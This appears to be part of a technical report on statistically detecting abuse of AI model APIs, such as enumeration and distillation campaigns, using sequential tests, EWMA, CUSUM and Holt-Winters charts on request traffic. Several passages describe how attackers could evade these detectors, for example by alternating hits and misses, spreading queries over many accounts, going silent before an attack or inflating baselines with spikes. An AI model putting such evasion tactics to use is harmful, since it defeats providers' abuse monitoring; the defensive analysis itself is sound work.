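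The results for suspects may overstate how well the random walk works. Jung and colleagues had labelled a machine a suspect if more than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed, and they acknowledge that this is nearly circular because the random walk looks for the same pattern. The known scanners give a fairer comparison because Bro had identified them separately. Bro caught all of these too, with no false alarms, so the random walk's clear advantage is speed, since it let a scanner try four addresses instead of 21.

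Of the 30 harmless machines that the random walk flagged, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. A crawler follows many dead links. A proxy passes on requests from many people, so its score is based on all their requests together, much as a reseller's account mixes its customers' requests to an AI model.

An attacker who knows a few valid addresses can evade the test by alternating hits with misses, which keeps the score between 1 and 4 indefinitely. In the version that Jung and colleagues tested, a decision was also final, so an attacker could begin with four known hits, be cleared, and then scan freely. Restarting the test after each clearance would prevent this, as would a CUSUM, a running total that never falls below zero. The method also scores each source separately, so an attacker who tries three addresses from each of many machines never reaches four misses from any one machine.

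### When a miss means little

The 80% and 20% figures came from network traffic and would have failed in Denmark. With 63% hits, the attacker's score would have tended to fall. If hits and misses came in random order, the test would have cleared the attacker about 89% of the time.

Random guessing would have been easy to spot. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and about 11 million records, so 14 million random guesses would have found around 15,000 people. The attacker found 8.8 million, so they must have had a much better way of choosing which numbers to try.

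The test could have worked with better assumptions. TechRadar's *'123456' password was the only thing standing between hacker and data* explains that companies are allowed to look up only people they have already identified. An honest company's lookups should therefore rarely miss. If the test assumes a hit rate of 99% for honest companies and 63% for attackers, each miss multiplies the score by 37 and each hit by only 0.64. Two misses among the first seven lookups would then trigger an alarm. The 99% is a guess, but the register's operator could have measured the real rate from its logs.

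A high miss rate is a weaker sign of enumeration on messengers, because honest users' lookups often miss too. Hagen and colleagues found that only 0.5% of American mobile numbers were on Signal. Even if a user's contacts were 20 times as likely as average to be on Signal, nine in ten lookups would miss. Counting the distinct numbers a user looks up works better than measuring the miss rate.

A very high share of hits can also be suspicious, because attackers can start from a leaked list of real phone numbers. When Gegenhuber and colleagues tested the numbers in a large Facebook leak, about half were still active on WhatsApp. Telegram told Hagen and colleagues that it cuts off some accounts after only 20 to 100 matches if their lookups find users unusually often.

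Legitimate programs can also start to produce failed lookups when their identifiers go out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) reexamined sequential hypothesis testing for networks where machines and services come and go, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

Some services give the same reply to hits and misses. For example, a password-reset page might always reply, "If this address has an account, we have sent it an email." This hides which addresses have accounts, as long as nothing else about the response differs. It also makes misses look the same as hits in a log that records only the reply, but the provider can separately log whether it sent an email.

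### Guessing at an AI interface

An attacker could use the same loop to look for hidden models, an AI agent's tools, a classifier's labels or the records in a model's training data. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers the search for training records. We can't infer from the messenger and network figures how common these searches are at AI companies, or how many requests they take.

Guessing model names is the closest match to guessing gift-card codes. The attacker requests plausible names of unreleased models and watches for a change in the error message. A customer's software normally requests the same one or two names all day, so even five distinct wrong names would be unusual. When a provider retires a model, many customers' requests will start failing at once, but each customer will be repeating one old name, which counts as only one distinct wrong name.

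Tool enumeration is harder to monitor. An attacker might ask an agent to use a long list of tools that may or may not exist. If the agent refuses in ordinary prose, the log would still record a successful request each time. To count misses, the provider would have to check the agent's attempted tool calls or read its replies.

Enumerating an image classifier's labels produces no misses to count, because the classifier gives some label to every picture. The attacker keeps sending varied pictures until new labels stop appearing. If a classifier had 100 equally likely labels, seeing all of them would take about 519 queries on average. It would take longer if some labels were rare.

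Testing whether a record was in the training data also leaves no misses, because the model returns a normal answer either way. The attacker submits the record and checks whether the model is unusually confident about it. The provider would have to rely on the number, content and timing of distinct inputs, as it does with extraction.

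## What does ordinary traffic to an AI model look like?

Most public knowledge about normal traffic comes from engineers who study request logs to plan server capacity and rarely look for abuse. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an early public log of this kind, with 10 million requests from an organisation that gave over 3,000 users access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

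Later logs are far larger. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud platform over four months. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests from a global marketplace for AI models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covered all 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users made on one platform in a year.

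Only the Alibaba log and the year-long log record which customer sent each request. The other two show the combined traffic to a model or group of models, which can look very different from any one customer's traffic.

### Days, nights and weekends

Requests usually follow the working day. On Alibaba's platform, they peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in volume, because the marketplace they studied has customers all over the world.

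Automated requests follow a different schedule from human ones. In the Azure log, chat traffic rose and fell with office hours, but API requests came in dense bursts at irregular times. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform for AI agents, which are programs that work through a task by calling a model repeatedly. About 36% of tasks there started without a person asking, and these were spread more evenly over the day than the rest. Some companies also save work for the night. *SageServe* (2025), a paper on cloud capacity, gives the example of summarizing company documents. Heavy use of an account at 4 a.m. is therefore weak evidence of abuse.

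The cycle does affect how easily a provider can notice a campaign in its total traffic. On the agent platform, the request rate on weekday nights was 17.6% of the daytime rate. A campaign that sent a steady stream equal to a fifth of the daytime traffic would raise the daytime total by 20% but more than double the nighttime total. To use this difference, the provider needs a separate baseline for each time of day.

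### Gaps between requests to one model

Xiang and colleagues measured the gaps between all requests to each of three general-purpose models over 20 minutes. The coefficients of variation (CVs) were above 1, so the traffic was burstier than a Poisson process.

The Gamma distribution can describe such gaps because it has a second parameter, the shape α, which sets the burstiness separately from the average:

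CV = 1 / √α

With α = 1, it is the exponential distribution of a Poisson process. With α = 4, the gaps are as regular as if someone had kept only every fourth request of a Poisson process. When α is below 1, there are many very short gaps and a few very long ones. These are the results for three accounts that all average one request a minute:

| Shape α | CV | Gaps under 1 second | Gaps over 5 minutes |
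|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | almost none | almost none |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 28% | 4.7% |

The Weibull distribution does a similar job by adding a power k to the exponential formula:

P(gap > s) = e^(−(s/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. If k is below 1, a request in the next second becomes less likely the longer it has been since the last one. This fits customers who send a burst of requests and then leave.

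Gamma fitted the gaps best for the largest of the three models and Weibull for the middle one, while even the exponential fitted the smallest well. These results only compare the distributions with each other. A strict statistical test would have rejected all three, because with so many gaps, even slight departures from a distribution show up.

Burstiness also changed over time. Traffic to Alibaba's largest model was bursty on a Monday and Tuesday but steady that Thursday and Friday. Traffic to a role-playing model stayed steady throughout the day that Xiang and colleagues examined, perhaps because people were typing most of the messages.

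Traffic to two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was close to a Poisson process, with a CV around or below 1. Multi-turn conversations may be part of the reason. They accounted for about 10% of requests to one of the models, and their turns were typically around 100 seconds apart.

Nixon and colleagues also found that most models had a CV above 1. For many of these, long gaps tended to follow long gaps and short gaps short ones, so a model stayed busy or quiet for a while. This affects a provider that waits for several high counts before raising an alarm. If 1% of windows were high and windows were independent, three in a row would happen by chance once in a million, but it happens much more often when busy periods persist.

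### Why large counts are more common than Poisson predicts

When the underlying rate changes, request counts become overdispersed, meaning their variance is larger than their mean. For example, a customer who averages ten requests an hour might send two in some hours and 25 in others.

The negative binomial distribution is a standard model for such counts. It treats each window as a Poisson process, but draws the rate for that window from a Gamma distribution. If the mean count is m and the Gamma's shape is r, then

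variance = m + m² / r

The second term is the extra variation that a Poisson process lacks. It becomes negligible when r is very large.

Suppose an account averages 10 requests an hour and the provider sets an alarm at 30. Under a Poisson model, the chance of reaching 30 in a given hour is about 1 in 4 million, so the account would set off a false alarm about once in 450 years. Now suppose the account's rate varies from hour to hour with r = 2. The mean is still 10, but the variance is 60, and the chance of reaching 30 is 2.5%, so the account would set off a false alarm every 40 hours on average.

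Zhang and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution to model clustering on a much finer scale, where several requests arrive within the same millisecond. They found this only in traffic to models with under 10 billion parameters, for which they report an average of 2.63 requests per millisecond. That average must exclude empty milliseconds, because the whole marketplace averaged only about 0.14. If requests arrived as a Poisson process at 0.14 per millisecond, milliseconds with at least one request would contain 1.07 on average, so many of the requests to small models probably came in batches. For larger models, the reported average was between 1 and 1.12, and Zhang and colleagues modelled the traffic using only Gamma-distributed gaps between requests.

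Large batches can be legitimate. According to *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a paper on running language models efficiently, customers with batch jobs typically send thousands to millions of requests at once. One of its examples is judging the sentiment of text stored in a database. A firm doing this with its own customer reviews could produce the same query log as a competitor copying the sentiment classifier.

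Comparing the CV of counts (as opposed to gaps) between accounts can also mislead providers, because it depends on how busy each account is. In a Poisson process with a mean count of m, the CV is 1/√m. An account that averages one request a minute therefore has a CV of 1, and an account that averages 100 a minute has a CV of 0.1, although both are equally random. Ranking accounts by this number would put many quiet ones at the top. The same effect may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues also found a lower CV of counts for small models than for the largest ones, since the small models received requests more often.

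### A few clients send most of the requests

Xiang and colleagues split two days of traffic to Alibaba's smallest general-purpose model by client. A client is a person or an application, such as a chatbot, which may have many users. Of the 2,412 clients, the 29 most active sent 90% of the requests.

No single rate limit would work well for both groups. The model received 767 million requests in the month studied. If those two days were typical, the 29 largest clients averaged about 550 requests a minute each, and the other 2,383 averaged less than one. A cap of 60 a minute would block most of the large clients' traffic but let an average small client increase its traffic 80-fold.

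The small clients would still have averaged about 1,070 requests a day, more than the 860 per account on the busiest day of Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude. The comparison is rough, because the two platforms have different customers and a few fairly busy clients probably raise the average. Still, a provider with customers like these could not have picked out the campaign's accounts by their daily volume.

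The request rates of the four largest clients varied widely over the two days, but the burstiness of three of them barely changed. The fourth became less predictable only in the early morning, when it sent very few requests. For clients like these, a change in burstiness might be more informative than a change in rate. However, Xiang and colleagues showed this stability only for large clients, and most accounts send too few requests for a reliable CV.

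Large clients can also change a model's total traffic. The smallest model had a burst on Tuesday night, when one of its largest and burstiest clients was unusually active. A provider watching only that total might have suspected an attack involving many accounts.

Requests to reasoning models were less concentrated among a few clients. Ten of 25,913 clients sent half the requests to one of these models, and clients that were not bursty sent a larger share of the traffic.

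### A model's baseline does not fit its customers

Suppose 1,000 customers each run a program that calls a model exactly once a minute, starting at random moments. The gaps between each customer's requests are all 60 seconds, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is 0. Together, the customers' requests reach the model about 17 times a second at irregular intervals, and the CV of those gaps is 0.999. The combined traffic looks like a Poisson process even though each customer's requests are evenly spaced.

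If the provider treated the combined traffic's CV of about 1 as normal for individual accounts, it would flag all 1,000. An account with a CV far from 1 therefore isn't necessarily unusual, even though traffic to reasoning models is near-Poisson. The Gamma and Weibull fits and the clustering within milliseconds also describe combined traffic, so they don't show what is normal for one account either. The provider can use such figures to monitor a model's total traffic, but it needs a separate baseline for accounts.

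### When software agents are ordinary customers

Many honest customers now use agents, which can send requests faster than a person could type. A coding agent might ask the model what to do, read a file, send the contents back, edit the file and run a test, with a new request to the model after each step. Flagging every account that exceeds human typing speed therefore no longer separates abuse from ordinary automated use.

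*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Each instruction from a developer led to an average of 8.8 calls to the model. The model typically took 5.7 seconds to respond, and a tool typically took 0.3 seconds to run. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes.

Based on these medians, a typical instruction leads to nine calls 6 seconds apart, followed by a 90-second gap before the first call of the next instruction. The mean gap is 15.3 seconds and the CV is 1.72. Although software sent eight of every nine requests, the CV is similar to that of account B in the first section, whose traffic resembled a person asking a few quick questions.

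Agents are common in office software too. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari et al., 2026) covers 121 million calls from Microsoft 365 products. In a research tool, software made 89% of the calls without waiting for the user, and each user message led to 9.4 calls on average. Even in an ordinary chat product, software made 60% of the calls. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) reports that agents also triggered most requests on two Alibaba clusters that serve a paid coding product.

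The traffic a company sees depends on where it counts queries. A company running a chat website can count the messages each person types, and 50 in a minute would be very unusual. The company that supplies the underlying model sees all the calls the website's software makes for all its users, perhaps through a single API key.

The shortest gaps come from requests sent in parallel. In the year-long log, when a user sent another request to the same model, it came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time, and within 10 seconds around 80% of the time. Few models can finish an answer in 0.1 seconds, so the user's software probably didn't wait for an answer before sending the next request.

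This figure counts requests, so users weigh on it in proportion to how many they send, and it doesn't mean that half of all users were so fast. Nixon and colleagues also calculated gaps for each user, and these were typically minutes long for most of the year. A rule that flagged every gap under 0.1 seconds might affect only a minority of accounts, but they would include many of the heaviest customers.

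### How a baseline goes out of date

Traffic to the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined into early 2026. The typical gap between a user's queries became shorter towards the end of this period, possibly because more users were using agents. The most popular models also changed, which matters because gaps varied by model. Gaps were shortest for MiniMax-M2.5, which many customers used for coding and agents, and longest for DeepSeek-R1, whose long answers take time to read.

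Even a modest change in ordinary traffic can make an alarm threshold unreliable. Suppose a typical customer's average gap between queries falls from four minutes to three, raising the average from 15 queries per hour to 20. The provider had set its alarm at 27, about three standard deviations above the old mean. If requests follow a Poisson process, the chance of a false alarm in any hour rises from 0.3% to 7.8%. A provider with 10,000 such customers would go from about 33 false alarms an hour to 780. If the gaps became longer instead, false alarms would fall, but an attacker could send more queries without reaching the threshold.

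Updating the baseline regularly helps, but recent traffic may include attacks. None of these logs label requests as honest or malicious, so their "ordinary" traffic is whatever customers sent. Nixon and colleagues found that many users started calling one popular model at around the same time. They suggest that these may have been related accounts or coordinated applications, possibly trying to get around the platform's limits. Someone might do that for a large but legitimate job, and a distillation campaign could look the same. If the provider included a month of such traffic in its baseline, a later distillation campaign would look more normal.

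## How does a moving average turn request counts into an alarm?

Suppose an account averages 10 requests a minute and its counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation (σ) is the square root of 10, or 3.16. Then someone starts using the account to copy the model, and the average rises to 15.

The simplest alarm is a limit on each minute's count, three standard deviations above the mean:

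10 + 3 × 3.16 = 19.5

Statisticians call this a control limit, after the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 to monitor manufacturing. During the attack, the count reaches 20 in about one minute out of eight, so the alarm would take eight minutes on average to go off. On an ordinary day, the same limit would produce about five false alarms.

This limit ignores earlier minutes. An ordinary minute has 15 or more requests about one time in 12, so one such minute is weak evidence of an attack. But five ordinary minutes in a row total 75 or more requests only about one time in 1,700. A moving average lets the provider use that stronger evidence.

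### The simple moving average

A simple moving average is the mean of the last *w* counts. If the counts are independent, its standard deviation is σ / √w, so the control limit can be much closer to the mean. With nine one-minute windows it is

10 + 3 × 3.16 / √9 = 13.2

If every minute of the attack had exactly 15 requests, each new minute would replace a 10 with a 15 and raise the average by 0.56. The average would cross the limit in the sixth minute.

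A simple moving average gives all nine counts the same weight and then drops each one abruptly. If an hour contains one large spike, the average therefore jumps twice, once when the spike enters the window and once when it leaves. The provider also has to store nine counts for every account.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs only one stored number per account. If x_t is the latest count and z_(t−1) the previous average, then

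z_t = a × x_t + (1 − a) × z_(t−1)

The weight *a* is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.2, the latest count has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The counts from the last five minutes have 67% of the total weight. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990), Roberts first described this method for control charts in 1959.

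To set a limit, the provider needs the variance of the average, V. The latest count is independent of the previous average, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Once the average has been running for a while, V is the same from one minute to the next:

V = a²σ² + (1 − a)²V

Solving for V gives σ² × a / (2 − a). The limit, L standard deviations above the mean, is therefore

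limit = mean + L × σ × √(a / (2 − a))

With a = 0.2, the square root is one third. For L = 3, the limit is 10 + 3 × 3.16 / 3 = 13.2, the same as for the nine-minute simple average. If the attack sends exactly 15 requests a minute, the EWMA rises from 10 to 11.0, 11.8, 12.4, 13.0 and 13.4 over successive minutes, crossing the limit in the fifth.

V is smaller in the first few minutes because the average starts from a fixed number. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recommends using tighter limits during this period, and SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the formula, which multiplies V by 1 − (1 − a)^(2t), where *t* is the number of windows so far. The limit for the example account would be 11.9 in the first minute and 12.9 in the fourth, so an account that sent 15 requests a minute from the start would raise the alarm in the fourth minute instead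 of the fifth.

Lucas and Saccucci suggest speeding up the start differently, by beginning the average halfway between the mean and the limit. The example account's average would then start at 11.6 and cross the limit in the third minute. This could suit accounts a provider has just restored after a suspension, or new accounts that might be replacing banned ones.

### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) in 1954. As lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain, it keeps a running total of deviations from the expected level and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. For detecting a rise, the total is

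S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary traffic from building up a total. It is usually half the rise that the provider wants to detect, here 2.5. Each minute then adds however much its count exceeds 12.5, or subtracts the shortfall.

The halfway point works because it is close to the count that would be equally likely under either average. For Poisson counts with averages of 10 and 15, the exact point is 5 / ln(1.5), or about 12.3. A CUSUM is therefore closely related to the test for network scanners described earlier, which multiplied a score after each miss and divided it after each hit, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

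The table assumes exactly 15 requests in every minute of the attack and a CUSUM threshold of 15.8, which is five standard deviations. An asterisk marks the first value above the limit.

| Minute of the attack | Nine-minute average (limit 13.2) | EWMA (limit 13.2) | CUSUM (limit 15.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
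| 5 | 12.8 | 13.4* | 12.5 |
| 6 | 13.3* | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 17.5* |

The CUSUM is slower here only because of its settings. With k set to half a standard deviation (1.6), it would also cross its threshold in the fifth minute, but it would raise more false alarms. When Lucas and Saccucci set the two methods to the same false alarm rate, they found little practical difference. For a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, the EWMA took an average of 5.71 windows to raise an alarm and the CUSUM took 5.75.

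An attacker could delay the EWMA's alarm by going silent before the attack. If the example account sends nothing for ten minutes, its EWMA falls to about 1, and an attack at 15 requests a minute would then take ten minutes to cross the limit instead of five. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so its alarm would still go off in the seventh minute. A provider can get the same protection by never letting the EWMA fall below the account's mean.

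### How long until a false alarm?

The usual measure of a control chart's performance is its average run length, the mean number of windows until the first alarm. It should be long for ordinary traffic and short during an attack. In the standard example, given in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, counts follow a normal distribution and the chart has limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. Of ordinary windows, 0.27% fall outside these limits, so a false alarm comes every 370 windows on average.

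The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. If the windows are independent, about one in ten of these charts would raise a false alarm within the first 39 windows.

The normal distribution also fits single counts poorly. The example account's ordinary traffic would exceed the upper limit about once every 741 minutes under the normal distribution, but once every 290 under the Poisson distribution, because unusually high counts are more common than unusually low ones. The error is smaller for averages, since combining several counts makes the distribution more symmetrical.

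Lucas and Saccucci calculated run lengths for many values of *a*, choosing L each time so that false alarms came every 500 windows on average. A weight of 1 means no averaging. The second column gives the new average for the example account after each of their rises.

| Rise, in standard deviations | New average of the account | Windows to alarm, a = 1 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
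| 0.5 | 11.6 | 201 | 41.8 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 54.6 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 14.7 | 17.9 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

These figures are for normally distributed measurements whose spread stays the same when the mean rises. Poisson counts become more variable as their mean rises, which is one reason the single-minute limit needed only eight minutes to detect the attack at 15 requests a minute. An EWMA would still usually be faster.

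A run length of 500 would be fine for a machine that an engineer checks once a day. For a provider that checked 10,000 accounts every minute, the same run length would produce 20 false alarms a minute. With hourly windows and a run length of 5,000, the provider would get 48 false alarms a day.

Increasing the run length, the time between false alarms, slows detection by a much smaller proportion. Lucas and Saccucci found the best settings for several combinations of run length and rise. When they increased the run length from 500 windows to 5,000, the time to detect a rise of one standard deviation increased from 10.2 windows to 15.2. For a rise of two standard deviations, it increased from 3.5 to 4.8.

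### Choosing the weight, the limit and the window

Lucas and Saccucci recommend deciding how often false alarms may occur and which size of rise matters most, then looking up the *a* and L that detect that rise fastest. With one false alarm every 500 windows, the best *a* is about 0.05 for a rise of 0.5 standard deviations, 0.12 to 0.15 for a rise of 1, and 0.36 for a rise of 2. The attack on the example account is a rise of 1.6 standard deviations, so an *a* of 0.2 is reasonable.

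With a small *a*, the average detects small, lasting rises but responds slowly to large ones. With *a* = 0.05 and L = 3, it would take more than 40 requests in a single minute to push the average over the limit. Lucas and Saccucci address this by running a single-window limit alongside the average. They set this second limit at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, or about 23 to 24 requests in the example, so that it adds few false alarms. The second limit also helps against an attacker who goes silent to lower the average and then sends a large burst.

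Raising L makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, most of all for rises that only just exceed the limit. With a = 0.2, raising L from 3 to 4 moves the limit from 13.2 to 14.2 requests a minute. The average would then take nine minutes instead of five to cross the limit during an attack at exactly 15 requests a minute, and two minutes instead of one during an attack at 30.

The length of the window matters in much the same way. Over five minutes, the example account averages 50 requests with a standard deviation of 7.1. The attack raises this to 75, above even the single-window limit of 71. But the provider has to wait for the window to end, and a long window can hide a short burst. For example, 30 extra requests in one minute would easily exceed the one-minute limit but would hardly show in an hourly count that averages 600 with a standard deviation of 24.

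If requests followed a Poisson process, a very long window could detect almost any lasting increase. Suppose the account's average rose from 10 requests a minute to 11. Its daily total would rise from 14,400 to 15,840, which is 12 times the Poisson standard deviation of 120. Real customers' totals vary much more than that. If the account's daily total had a standard deviation of 20%, or 2,880 requests, the same rise would be only half a standard deviation.

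### When the counts are noisier than Poisson

Suppose the example account is overdispersed, with a variance of 40 instead of 10. The standard deviation doubles to 6.3, and the limit for an EWMA with a = 0.2 and L = 3 rises to 16.3. An attack at 15 requests a minute would bring the average close to 15 and keep it there, so the alarm would go off only if chance pushed the average above the limit. With a = 0.05, the limit would be 13.0, and the average would cross it in the nineteenth minute.

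A provider that assumes a Poisson distribution gets too many false alarms if its request counts vary more than Poisson counts would. Weiß (2023), in *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, simulated an EWMA with a = 0.1 for counts averaging 5. With Poisson counts, a false alarm came every 371 windows on average. With the same mean but a variance five thirds as large as the mean, one came every 93 windows.

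Weiß also designed a chart that responds to the shape of the distribution. In a Poisson distribution, the average of x(x − 1) equals the square of the average of x. One version keeps an EWMA of x(x − 1) and another of x, then divides the first by the square of the second. The result should stay near 1 if the counts are Poisson. For the overdispersed account it would be about 1.3, and for a program that sent exactly 10 requests every minute it would be 0.9. In the simulation, this chart detected the higher variance after 32 windows, compared with 93 for the ordinary EWMA.

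It could therefore detect a customer's traffic becoming more erratic even if the average stayed the same. But few customers send Poisson traffic, so a provider would have to compare the ratio with the account's own past values instead of with 1.

The limits also assume that each window is independent of the last. *A Year in LLM Serving* found that busy periods tend to persist, which makes averages more variable than the formula predicts. If each minute's count had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halved with each further minute, an EWMA with a = 0.2 would have a standard deviation 53% larger than predicted. A limit meant to be three standard deviations above the mean would then be only about two above it. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* reports more false alarms with correlated data and proposes an EWMA with limits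 that move with the traffic.

### How a spike hides what follows

So far, the expected mean and standard deviation have been fixed numbers from past traffic. Many monitoring systems instead keep recalculating them from recent windows and compare the latest count with the result. AWS documentation describes taking the average or median over a period, then adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation to get a normal range. The range adapts to each customer without manual work, but an attack soon becomes part of the traffic used to calculate it.

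Suppose the example account's last ten counts, oldest first, were 10, 5, 15, 7, 13, 10, 10, 6, 14 and 10. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 3.16, so the limit is 19.5. In the next minute the account sends 60 requests, which triggers an alarm. The ten most recent counts now include the 60, which raises their mean to 15, their standard deviation to 15.3 and the limit to 61.

The account can then send 40 requests a minute, four times its normal rate, without another alarm. After ten minutes at that rate, the baseline consists entirely of attack traffic. If the analyst dismissed the first alarm as a one-off, nothing further would draw attention to the account.

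Engineers at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, found that a spike could make their own detector stop finding anomalies. The company's *How to use Prometheus to efficiently detect anomalies at scale* explains that the standard deviation squares each value's difference from the average, so a spike can increase it much faster than it increases the average. The range of "normal" values then becomes too wide.

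An even worse mistake is to include the latest count in its own baseline. Among ten counts, none can be more than three standard deviations from their mean, however large it is, so an alarm that requires more than three would never go off.

One remedy is a lagged baseline, which leaves out the most recent windows. With a five-minute lag, the spike of 60 wouldn't affect the limit for five minutes, and each of those minutes at 40 requests would raise an alarm. The lag has to be longer than the time an analyst needs to respond, because the limit goes up once the spike enters the baseline.

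The provider can also replace the mean with the median, which is still 10 for the ten counts after the spike. The median distance from the median can replace the standard deviation, once it is multiplied by 1.48 to make the two comparable for normally distributed data. These changes give a limit of 23 before the spike and 26 after it, so 40 requests would still raise an alarm. The method fails when high counts make up more than about half of the baseline.

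A third option is to stop updating the baseline during an alarm. The limit in the example would stay at 19.5, and every minute with 40 requests would exceed it. But if the customer has launched a popular product, the alarm will continue until an analyst accepts the new level. Resuming updates automatically after a set time would save the analyst work, though an attacker could wait until then.

Lucas and Saccucci tested a rule for isolated outliers. A single count more than four standard deviations from the mean doesn't enter the average, but two in a row raise an alarm. The rule suits measurements that are occasionally wrong, and Lucas and Saccucci advise against using it routinely. It would be risky for request counts, since an attacker could send 60 requests every other minute and 10 in between. The detector would ignore every burst, and the account would average 35 requests a minute without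 an alarm.

### Tests on hospital visits

Public health departments have tested several of these methods on a similar problem, detecting disease outbreaks from daily counts of hospital visits. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, added 310 kinds of simulated outbreak to real counts from emergency departments around Seattle. They set every method to give one alert per 100 days on the original counts.

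A detector that used the previous seven days as its baseline caught 34% of the simulated outbreaks. Moving that baseline back two days raised this to 39%. Two EWMA detectors with 28-day baselines and a similar lag caught 41% with a = 0.4 and 45% with a = 0.9. The detector with a = 0.9, which averages less, did better, perhaps partly because many of the outbreaks were short. A regression model that accounted for the day of the week, the month and holidays caught 54%.

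All of the methods did poorly on gradual outbreaks. Busy series were also difficult. The regression model detected 85% of outbreaks in series averaging two visits a day, but only 28% in series averaging 60. Jackson and colleagues added the same numbers of cases to both, and a fixed number of extra requests would similarly be harder to detect in a busy account than in a quiet one.

Tokars, Burkom and colleagues improved the lagged seven-day method without allowing more alerts in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (2009). They tested it on one-day increases in visits to American military clinics and civilian emergency departments. The best combination of changes for each setting raised the detection rate from 41% to 82% for the clinics and from 40% to 65% for the emergency departments.

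Part of the improvement came from setting a minimum for the standard deviation. If an account sends nothing for a week, its standard deviation is zero, and one request is infinitely many standard deviations above the mean. With a minimum of 0.2, one request would still be five standard deviations above. Tokars and colleagues got much better results with a minimum of 1. Lengthening the baseline from seven days to 28 also helped, because a standard deviation based on seven counts is unreliable.

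They also adjusted for the total number of visits to each facility. An AI provider could do the same on the day it releases a new model. If an account normally sends one in every 1,000 requests and the platform's total rises from 1 million to 1.5 million, the provider would expect 1,500 requests from that account instead of 1,000.

Using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends helped only where their counts differed. It raised the detection rate for the clinics from 62% to 77% when Tokars and colleagues used plain counts and a 28-day baseline. For the emergency departments, which were about as busy at weekends as on weekdays, the rate fell slightly because each baseline had to include older data.

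### Holt-Winters smoothing

Holt-Winters smoothing extends the EWMA to traffic with a daily cycle. It predicts each count by adding a baseline level, a trend and a seasonal effect for that time of day, and updates each of the three with its own weighted average. Brutlag, in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, used it at the internet service WebTV. With five-minute windows, Brutlag's program stored 288 seasonal effects, one for each window of the day. It also stored each window's typical prediction error, and counted a violation when traffic differed from the prediction by more than two or three times that error. By default, an alarm required seven violations in nine windows.

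With these settings, an alarm takes at least half an hour, which is far too slow to catch the 70-second attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Brutlag designed the method for busy networks. *Holt-Winters Forecasting Applied to Poisson Processes in Real-Time* (Miller, 2007) adapts it to smaller counts, such as incoming orders, which are closer to the number of requests a single account makes.

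## What do the gaps between requests reveal that counts do not?

All the charts in the previous section start from a count, so two accounts with the same counts get the same score. Suppose a script and a person each send 60 requests in an hour, with a mean gap of 60 seconds. The script runs on a timer, and its gaps have a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The person asks a few quick questions, goes away and comes back, which gives a standard deviation of 120 seconds. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.05 for the script and 2 for the person.

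One-minute counts would show some of the regularity in an account's timing, but detecting it in a script that sent a request every second would require much shorter windows. The coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps works at any request rate because it measures their variation relative to the account's own mean gap.

### Burstiness on a fixed scale

The CV has no fixed upper limit, so researchers often convert it to a burstiness score:

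B = (CV − 1) / (CV + 1)

Kim and Jo's *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) credits this formula to Goh and Barabási's *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (2008). B is −1 for perfectly even gaps and 0 for a Poisson process, and it approaches 1 for extremely bursty traffic. It is −0.90 for the script and 0.33 for the person.

Because the CV of n gaps can't exceed √(n − 1), the highest possible B is 0.77 for 60 gaps but only 0.33 for five. A score of 0.33 therefore means moderate burstiness in the first case and the most extreme burstiness possible in the second. Kim and Jo propose a corrected score:

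A = (√(n + 1) × CV − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) × CV + √(n − 1))

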